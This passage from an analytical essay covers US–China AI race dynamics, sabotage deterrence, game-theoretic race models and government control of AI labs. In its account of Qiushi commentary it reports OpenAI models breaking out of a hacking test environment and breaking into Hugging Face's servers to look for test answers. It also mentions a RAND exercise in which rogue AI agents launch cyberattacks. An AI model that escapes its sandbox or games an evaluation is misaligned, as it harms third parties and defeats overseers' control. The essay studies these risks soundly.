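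Cyberattacks may not be a substitute. MIRI mentions Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium enrichment centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have hit. AI chips belong to many companies and come in different designs, and operators can switch them off when something goes wrong. If an attacker corrupts a training run, developers can go back to an earlier saved version. In exercises where people played the American and Chinese governments, Abecassis often saw both sides sabotage each other and continue more slowly, but he had never seen sabotage stop AI development altogether.

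Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is more fragile than this. The supply chain for the best chips could take months or years to recover from an attack, and a country that tried to protect everything would have less money and time for research. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. For example, threats against the riskiest methods might push developers towards safer ones.

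How much damage an attack must do depends on the size of the lead. If a country is seven months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months removes most of its advantage. But if that country retaliates and delays the attacker equally, the lead returns to seven months and both countries have lost six months.

Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state that gives in has to stop its project, while one that refuses loses it only if the attack succeeds, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the costs of protecting the project and the signs of growing alarm would still restrain the state. MIRI concludes that the attacker would probably have to threaten something beyond the project, such as the rival's wider economy. This could deter better, but it would also be more likely to start a war.

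### Escalation

The 2018 American nuclear posture review said the United States might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney therefore doubt that China would dare to sabotage American AI. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could increase their doubts about sabotage by promising massive retaliation, hiding its progress and protecting its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney admit that this is risky too, but don't consider it obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM.

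Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other's AI programme with near paranoia, and described the likely result as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the aggressor is the state that tries to dominate everyone else, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as they learn what superintelligence could do, just as governments came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Starting with small attacks would also give a rival time to back down.

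Wildeford and Delaney objected that the victim of an attack might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because an anonymous attack can wreck a project just as well. Their reply doesn't cover small attacks, which are supposed to warn the victim that a particular rival is losing patience. A victim that blames someone else, or mistakes sabotage for a technical fault, will miss the warning. An attacker therefore has to choose between hiding its identity to avoid retaliation and revealing it to make its threats clear.

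### How likely is an attack?

Delaney gave rough probabilities for the three claims behind MAIM. He put a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose its power, a 60 percent chance on it then using attacks to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance on the United States then backing down. These are personal guesses, but although each step is more likely than not, multiplying them gives only about a 25 percent chance that the whole argument holds.

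The first claim also depends on what Chinese leaders expect from AI. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that existing methods will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr found that most reports described Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. A government with this view has little reason to start a war over a training run.

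In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of political factors that make preventive war more or less likely and applied it to three scenarios. They did not assume that sabotage is inevitable. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely if a state is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent one. The RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same result.

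Fearon's formula offers one possible explanation. Take δ as 0.5 again, and compare two states that each face a rival whose chance of winning a war is about to rise by 40 percentage points:

| | Rival's chance of winning now | Rival's chance later | δp₂ − p₁ | When the state attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State trying to keep its monopoly** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | If war costs it less than 0.6 |
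| **State trying to prevent a monopoly** | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.05 | Never |

The first state is strong enough to expect to win a war now, so it has more to gain by fighting before its advantage disappears. The second would be risking an even fight. MAIM is mainly about the second case, in which a weaker state tries to stop the leader.

The first case has a somewhat reassuring precedent in the United States, which had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not go to war to keep it. A state with AGI might expect to lose less by attacking, especially if it thought hacking alone could cripple a competitor. But if the competitor has nuclear weapons, war could still cause enormous losses.

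Fearon himself is sceptical that AGI would make preventive war worthwhile. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that a disarming strike would have to succeed in thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its nuclear systems from outside networks or hide warheads abroad. If AI made submarines easy to find in the ocean, the great powers could move them to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. In his 1995 model's terms, AGI would do little to raise a state's chance of conquering a nuclear power, so the nuclear power's leaders would have less reason to attack first, and they would face devastating retaliation if they did.

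But in the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that a state might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. He suggests discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, or offering benefits for leaving the project alone. Threats of retaliation are least credible against secret sabotage, which is also the kind of attack a cautious state is most likely to try.

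The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that powerful AI is about to change the world, they may also convince them that it is worth attacking a rival to keep it from building such AI, but keeping quiet would leave leaders unprepared. The advocates of MAIM want governments to understand the stakes, because a state that doesn't fear its rival's AI will not make credible threats against that rival, but the same fear could lead a state to attack when it should have waited.

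### Attacks on data centres

Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026 gave some support to the claim that AI's physical infrastructure is vulnerable. Data centres are large and cannot move, and a state does not need nuclear weapons to damage one.

The strikes are weak evidence about what nuclear powers would do to each other. Iran hit buildings outside the United States, so it did not risk the consequences of bombing the American mainland. It also did not have to stop a national AI programme, which could move work to other sites after losing a few data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme is similarly weak, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

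Five months later, the possibility of American attacks on Chinese AI became a public controversy. In CNAS's August report, Stokes considers four situations: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, or both have it. He recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI, which would make a mistaken attack less likely.

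The reaction shows how such planning can worsen a security dilemma. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, described the report as suggesting military strikes and said the recommendation had been widely criticised as reckless. Stokes's list of recommendations calls for an exercise, not strikes. But a Chinese official who read only the entry might conclude that influential Americans wanted to bomb China's data centres, and might advise the government to protect the centres or prepare to retaliate. Even an accurate summary could cause some alarm, since states often rehearse what they might really do.

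An exercise like the ones Abecassis had seen could also reduce the danger, because the American officials taking part would learn that an attack could slow China down but not stop it.

### Adding sabotage to the race models

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) built a series of games in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

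Root then added "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might bring, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition made the competition more intense and less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition lets states punish cheating in Stafford and Trager's model. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to suggest why repetition might not help. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. A gunslinger who is shot in the back dies, so he can't punish the betrayal later. States would face the same problem if wonder weapons could permanently eliminate a rival.

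In a single-period version of Fearon's model, the temptation to strike first rules out a stable peace when striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two states' combined costs of fighting. Suppose the stakes are worth 1 and striking first raises that chance from 30 to 70 percent. If fighting costs each side 0.1, no stable peace is possible, because the gain of 0.4 exceeds the combined cost of 0.2. If it costs each side 0.3, peace can last. Hacking a training run costs far less than nuclear war, so two states could easily reach a point at which they constantly sabotage each other but avoid open war.

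Only one of Root's additions helped. When he included shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, the two countries could have reason to cooperate to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Shared danger had a similar effect in the games where countries could only speed up or slow down.

Sabotage can also have opposite effects on safety, depending on who does it. The 2013 model with public information can show this if one player's attack reduces the other's capability. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, its rival has 0.5 and enmity is 1. An attack by either side costs the other 0.3:

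| | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sabotage** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| **Rival attacks leader** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| **Leader attacks rival** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 30% |
| **Both attack** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

An attack by the laggard has the same effect as a theft that closes the gap, while an attack by the leader gives the leader more room for safety. If both attack, the effects cancel out, much as they did in the exercises Abecassis described.

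Like a crackdown on copying, an attack by the leader can backfire by making the rival more hostile. With enmity at 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 without attacking. If an attack increases the leader's lead to 0.7 but raises the rival's enmity to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.7.

Neither player can decide to stop in this version of the model, so it leaves out the strongest argument for MAIM. It also leaves out the extra time that attacks might give safety researchers. If both sides lost a year of progress but alignment work continued, mutual sabotage could lower the risk even with the lead unchanged. But developers under constant attack might spend that year on repairs, or struggle to tell a misaligned model from one that an enemy had tampered with.

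### Protection instead of threats

Some of MAIM's critics want states to make attacks less useful. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also spy on the other's progress, keep up in AI and prepare its society for attacks. The United States could hide, disperse and defend its data centres and improve its general cyber security. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make AI infrastructure more resilient. They would develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

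These proposals conflict with MAIM, because Mazarr wants data centres to survive an attack so that neither side is tempted to start one, while Hendrycks and Khoja want them to stay vulnerable so that each side can stop the other. Which approach is safer depends mostly on how quickly AI will change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others, so no single advance would bring complete dominance. In Fearon's model, small steps give a declining state little reason to attack, and resilience reduces that reason further.

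If an intelligence explosion gave one country an overwhelming advantage within months, well-protected data centres would make the problem worse. The leader could finish its project inside them, and a rival that expected this would want to attack before the defences were ready. Under Mazarr's plan, the rival would have to trust a promise that the leader might soon be strong enough to break. Under MAIM, the rival could at least sabotage the project, but only if its leaders recognised the danger in time and were willing to risk a war.

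Both countries could also adopt parts of each plan, since each would have good reason to protect its own data centres while looking for ways to disable the other's. The result would provide neither the security that Mazarr wants nor the reliable mutual vulnerability on which MAIM depends. This outcome would be hard to avoid without some agreement on what each side may protect, because a government that left its AI exposed to encourage stability would be relying on its rival to do the same.

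## 2023–2026: Do governments see the risk of misaligned AI?

A state will sabotage a rival's AI project or restrain its own only if its leaders take advanced AI seriously. People who studied the race between labs concluded that contestants who grasp the danger will hold back. The heads of the leading labs have at least acknowledged the danger publicly. In 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, opens by quoting that statement and argues that a bigger danger would not slow the race. If the race is now between governments, it matters whether presidents and prime ministers also believe in the danger, and whether that belief would change what they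 do.

### What leaders have said

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also quotes his warning that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes. The danger in these passages comes from people misusing AI that does what they want.

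President Trump faced a more direct question in September 2026. Two Anthropic researchers had warned that AI might soon cause human extinction (CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). Amodei had then called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. Asked about this in Ireland the next day, Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. He also argued that winning the race would help to deal with the risks (AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Both points don't fit well with his claim that the dangers won't happen.

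Trump sounded less certain in November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Neither remark shows that he had misalignment in mind. His treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, which a government might want simply because AI makes mistakes.

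Chinese publications had been more explicit. In July, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?") by 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on an accident at OpenAI. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws, and had barred them from going online directly. The models broke out of their test environment, inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong Yan compares them to a pupil who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

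Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, but also quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. The commentary recommended faster regulation and argued against refusing to develop AI. It blamed the accident on the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety.

The printed journal went further on 16 November with *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on meeting the challenges of global AI governance. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. This is close to the standard account of misalignment. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy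 at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons, and the gap between rich and poor countries. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. But the sentence was probably deliberate, because the journal's website republished that part of the essay on 27 November as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

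The clearest statement by a head of government came from Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a speech on 30 November. His office published it under a title that began "We need to draw a line in the sand". Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and start to improve itself without human direction.

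All these people had other reasons for what they said. Trump wanted to protect an American lead. Qing Yuan's essay also attacks unnamed countries for restricting exports, so its talk of shared danger supports China's case for fewer restrictions. Burnham's country is behind both the United States and China, so it has less to lose from a slower race. Their statements show which arguments governments are willing to make in public, but they are weaker evidence of what leaders believe.

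### What governments have done and paid for

Policy should be better evidence of what governments believe than speeches, because governments have to give something up to enact it. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. According to Abiri, its supporters argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and others in September 2026. Voluntary commitments are a small step, and a government might ask for them because it was worried about hackers or bad publicity rather than misaligned AI.

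In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* points out that such criticism depends on superintelligence being close. The article wrongly argued that AI progress had plateaued, but its reasoning helps to interpret the decision. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would be unlikely to sell its main rival the means to build it, whether it feared Chinese domination or uncontrollable AI. The sale therefore suggests that the administration did not expect superintelligence soon. Trump could still believe that the winner of the AI race would dominate the world economy.

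China's actions are hard to interpret for a different reason. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, which fits Stokes's finding, in CNAS's report, that AGI is not the guiding aim of Chinese AI. This restraint might come from fear of misaligned AI, but it might equally come from a shortage of advanced chips or doubts that superintelligence is possible. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Some of their leaders talk openly about AI that improves itself, and the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". People who feared an intelligence explosion would probably be more cautious about building such a model.

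The policies Qing Yuan recommends are also milder than the warning, and none requires a Chinese lab to slow down. Qing Yuan calls for firm safety limits and human control, but also room for companies to experiment. International cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

The best evidence that a government sees this risk would be spending that makes sense only if AI might escape control. Britain and the United States pay for institutes that test advanced models, but their joint assessment of Kimi K3 measured its skill at hacking, which would interest even a government that worried only about foreign spies. Large budgets for alignment research would be stronger evidence. Qing Yuan calls for faster work on trustworthy AI and on tools for detecting risks, but mentions no funding amounts. The AGI programme proposed to Congress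 in 2024 included no safety measures.

By late 2026, political leaders were discussing loss of control in public, but they showed little sign of giving up anything important because of it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it.

### A simulated AI attack

Leaders who had never worried about misalignment might have to decide quickly whether they were facing it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. RAND ran the exercise four times, with participants playing the senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to recommend a response to the president.

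The participants chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they put great weight on identifying the attacker quickly. Many thought the United States couldn't respond adequately to such an attack with its current capabilities. If a rogue AI had already spread through so many systems, an effective response might be almost impossible. The participants wanted the government to prepare by improving its ability to analyse AI and cyberattacks, making essential infrastructure more resilient, and writing a detailed plan.

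The exercise can't show how likely officials think such an attack is, because the scenario assumed that it had happened. But it shows why their earlier beliefs would matter. Suppose that either China or a rogue AI is responsible, and the technical evidence is four times as likely if the AI did it. An official who had considered the two equally likely would now put the chance that China did it at 20 percent. An official who had considered China nine times as likely would still put it at 69 percent, and might recommend retaliating against China even if the AI was responsible.

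After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed within days that its models were responsible. A government might keep quiet if one of its secret models had attacked a foreign power.

### When fear makes restraint possible

If leaders did come to fear misalignment, would they slow down? In the RAND race model by Abraham and colleagues, they might. In general form, with A for finishing first, B for finishing second, x for a careful country's chance of beating a hasty one, and c for the shared cost of haste, Country 1's expected payoffs are:

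| | Country 2 keeps baseline pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps baseline pace** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

As before, mutual restraint is stable when the shared cost exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone:

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Governments' choices depend on the loss they perceive. With the numbers from the earlier example (A = 10, B = 2 and x = one quarter), the right side is 2. If each country would lose 100 in a disaster, both can hold back once they believe that accelerating raises the risk of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. A government that thinks it raises the risk by 1 point will accelerate.

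The size of the prize matters just as much. If a government thought the winner would get 3 and the loser 2, the right side would fall to 0.25, and an added risk of a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. A country that doubts AGI will bring dominance can therefore hold back even if it isn't very afraid of AGI. In this model, the most dangerous government is one that expects AGI to bring dominance but doesn't believe it is dangerous, as Trump seemed to in Ireland.

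Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and mention differing perceptions as a possible extension. If perceptions did differ, one sceptical government would be enough to start a race that the other considers disastrous. Suppose the United States thinks accelerating adds 1 point of risk, China thinks it adds 10, and the United States accelerates. China now expects to bear the danger whatever it does, so it gets 4 − 10 = −6 by holding back and 6 − 10 = −4 by accelerating. It therefore accelerates too.

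In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds until one of them builds AGI. They also earn something from ordinary AI along the way. In each round, a country earns C if both hold back and F if it alone accelerates, and p is the chance that nobody builds AGI. Restraint is then stable when:

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B) − (C − F) × p/(1 − p)

If faster development brings better products and higher profits, F is larger than C, and governments need to be more frightened than before. With the same numbers and an extra 0.5 per round for the country that accelerates, c must exceed 2.5 if AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is 10 percent, c must exceed 6.5, because the country expects to collect the extra profits for longer. So a distant danger may restrain governments less than a close one, even if they fully believe in it.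 But if haste caused accidents and a public backlash, C could be larger than F, and a distant AGI would make restraint easier.

Countries can do better if they can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider an arrangement in which both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Suppose each gets 1 per round when both hold back, 0.8 when both accelerate, and 1.5 when it alone accelerates. With a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, this threat makes restraint stable even if c is only 1. But each country has to notice when the other accelerates, and fear of AI does not help them do so.

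### When fear makes no difference

Tan's model starts later, when either player could release AGI. Its value is V, releasing it costs I, and it is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. If it is safe, the player who releases it gets most of the value and the other gets a share S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The leader's payoff minus the follower's is:

[(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I] − [SπV − (1 − π)D] = (1 − 2S)πV − I

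The loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both brackets and cancels out. A player who expects the rival to go ahead will therefore try to be first whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, suppose V is 20, I is 1, S is 0, π is 0.5 and D is 100. The leader expects 10 − 50 − 1 = −41 and the follower expects −50. Leading is better by 9, although the leader still expects a large loss. If D were 1,000, the payoffs would be −491 and −500, and the difference would still be 9.

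Tan calls this the "suicide region", where players race even though they expect to lose by it. When D is 100, the players race to release AGI once it is worth more than 2, but the leader expects to gain from releasing it only if it is worth more than 102. A bigger danger makes the region larger. When D is 1,000, the players still race once AGI is worth more than 2, but the leader expects to gain only if it is worth more than 1,002.

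In Tan's account, nuclear weapons differ from AGI because a state that does not launch a first strike can normally expect to survive. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more reason the state has to wait. Deciding not to release AGI does not protect a state if its rival releases an unsafe one.

Tan therefore predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI accident, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The break-in at Hugging Face was a very small warning shot, and the reactions were mixed. Two months later, Trump was still dismissing warnings about AI, but the heads of several labs were by then calling for a slowdown, and the language in *Qiushi* grew stronger in the autumn. Other events may have caused any of this.

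To change the payoffs, Tan suggests that whoever releases AGI should first have to deposit a large sum, and lose it if the AGI has no independent safety certificate. In the example, the deposit would have to be 200, twice each player's loss in a catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help. Like a fine, the deposit would need an authority above the players, and countries, unlike companies, don't have one. The players could also agree to share the prize. In the example, the follower's share would have to be 49.5 percent to remove the suicide region completely.

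### Starting a race and stopping one

These two models seem to contradict each other because Abraham and colleagues ask whether two countries would start to race, while Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a player who waits will see its rival go ahead. Tan's assumption corresponds to the right-hand column of the RAND table, where c also cancels out.

In Tan's example, both players would get 0 if neither released AGI, which is far better than −41 or −50. The model leaves this outcome out because it treats the rival's release as certain. A small extension can put it back. Let r be the chance that the rival will release AGI even if this player holds back, and keep S at 0. The player should then go first only if:

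πV − I > (1 − r)(1 − π)D

If r is 1, the right side disappears, which is Tan's result. If r is below 1, the size of the catastrophe matters again. With D at 100, the player should hold back if the rival is more than 18 percent likely to do the same. With D at 1,000, the threshold falls to 1.8 percent. A government that fears AI more therefore needs less trust in its rival to hold back, but it still needs some hope that restraint will work.

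Each government's public statements therefore show something about its own beliefs and also affect the other's decision. A Chinese official who hears Trump repeat that "whoever wins AI wins" has reason to think r is close to 1. An American who reads Qing Yuan's essay might lower their estimate of r, but perhaps only a little, because the essay doesn't propose slowing down. In *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts told CBS News that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

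The labs' behaviour fits this explanation. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement on extinction but continued to race, presumably because none of them expected the others to stop. OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superintelligence in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Yet in September 2026, Altman and Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, so they may sincerely want everyone to stop even though they won't stop alone.

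### Fear of a careless rival

Belief in the danger can also make a race worse. Tan considers a player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. This player expects a lower risk of catastrophe if it goes first, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out. The advantage of leading grows by D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety), an amount Tan calls the "saviour premium".

With V at 20, I at 1 and the player's own chance of safety at 0.5, the advantage of going first is:

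| | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's chance of safety is 0.4** | 19 | 109 |
| **Rival's chance of safety is 0.5** | 9 | 9 |
| **Rival's chance of safety is 0.6** | −1 | −91 |

A player who thinks its rival is slightly less careful becomes much keener to win as its fear of catastrophe grows. In the top row, it would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. In the bottom row, the player admits that its rival is more careful, and fear makes it stand aside. OpenAI promised in its Charter to do this for a "safety-conscious" rival.

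Most people seem to put themselves in the top row. Tan cites Musk, who presented xAI as a correction to Google and OpenAI, and Amodei, who has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence how careful the industry is. Writers on the race between countries make the same judgement. Aschenbrenner feared that China would take fewer precautions than the United States, while Zhong Yan thinks that American neglect of safety has already let AI go badly wrong. If leaders in both capitals accepted these arguments and also came to fear extinction, each government might race harder to stop the other from causing it.

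Trump's suggestion that winning would help deal with the risks follows the same logic, though he seemed to think those risks were small. Persuading him that they were large, without changing his other views, might make him more determined to win.

What a government believes about its own project therefore matters. The premium disappears if leaders think that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, because their own AI would be as dangerous as their rival's. The accident at OpenAI ought to have supported that view, since it happened at a leading American lab, but Zhong Yan used it mainly as evidence against the United States.

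### The most optimistic power tends to lead

Even if most governments feared misalignment, the lead would still tend to go to the powers that are most optimistic about the danger or care least about it, as Shulman and Armstrong warned in 2011.

Even sensible governments will disagree about the risk of misaligned AI, because experts do. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers thought that power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. Suppose that the true risk of a hurried project is 20 percent, and that three governments estimate it at 5, 20 and 35 percent. Their average is right, but the government that estimates 5 percent will hurry most and will probably finish first. The world then faces a 20 percent risk because of a decision based on an estimate of 5 percent.

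As with Bostrom's reckless labs, the problem gets worse with more players. Governments also have no authority above them that can overrule the most optimistic one, as companies do. With three governments, persuading the one that puts the risk at 20 percent that the true figure is 35 would make it more careful without changing the leader's plans, and might even make it easier for the leader to stay ahead.

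## 2024–2026: How far governments control AI companies

A government that comes to fear AI still has to change what its labs do. Race models with states as players assume that when the United States "holds back", its companies do too. The writers who predicted state takeovers expected governments to gain this control by seizing the labs, contracting with them or merging them. By December 2026, the US government had not seized any leading lab, but it had tried to make one accept terms that the lab refused.

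### Control without ownership

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 forecast by the research group Convergence Analysis, popularised the term for a government gradually gaining control over a lab's work without buying or seizing the lab. Security vetting, compulsory tests and export limits would all count. Almost any new rule therefore looks like a step towards soft nationalization, which makes the forecast hard to disprove. A better test of control is whether a government can make a lab do something it has refused to do.

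*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers the opposite extreme, in which the US government runs AGI development itself. The Defense Production Act might allow this without formal nationalization. The president would compel companies to accept contracts for the project, then use the act's powers over materials, services and facilities to reserve the necessary computing power. Nobody outside the project could then train a leading model. According to the paper, people dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

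Most of the study is about making such a project safer. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block new training runs, and the project could still abandon the race if alignment looked too difficult. Even a fully centralized project would therefore contain several decision-makers who might disagree, although it would count as one player in a race model.

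Bostrom warned in 2014 that governments could promptly nationalize a promising AI project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that they promise not to. One or more ordinary companies would build AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country. A single country might own up to 20 percent. The host government could still block dangerous products or stop development until a company met safety standards.

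Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so an American project would exclude almost everyone else from ownership. Share ownership is also very unequal. He estimates its Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, 1 is complete inequality) at about 0.90 to 0.92, but an American project's would be about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake.

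Foreign shareholders would also have less reason to race. In the earlier example from Tan's model, where AGI was worth 20 and had an even chance of being safe, going first was worth 9 more than following. If the follower received 20 percent of the value through its shares, the difference would fall to 5. Each player would still want to go first, and dividends would not reassure a government that feared the winner's army.

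The plan also depends on the host government keeping its promise. Bostrom suggests writing the promise into laws and treaties, and putting some data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the United States broke the promise. But more sites abroad would give spies more places to steal the weights.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

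The Pentagon's spokesman said it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or use autonomous weapons without human involvement, in a post reproduced in Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*. The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that they might eventually be critical for national defence.

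The dispute came to a head within a few days:

- **24 February 2026:** Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.
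- **27 February:** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company.
- **4 March:** Anthropic received formal notice of the designation. The same day, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

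Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. However, she also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

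But on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

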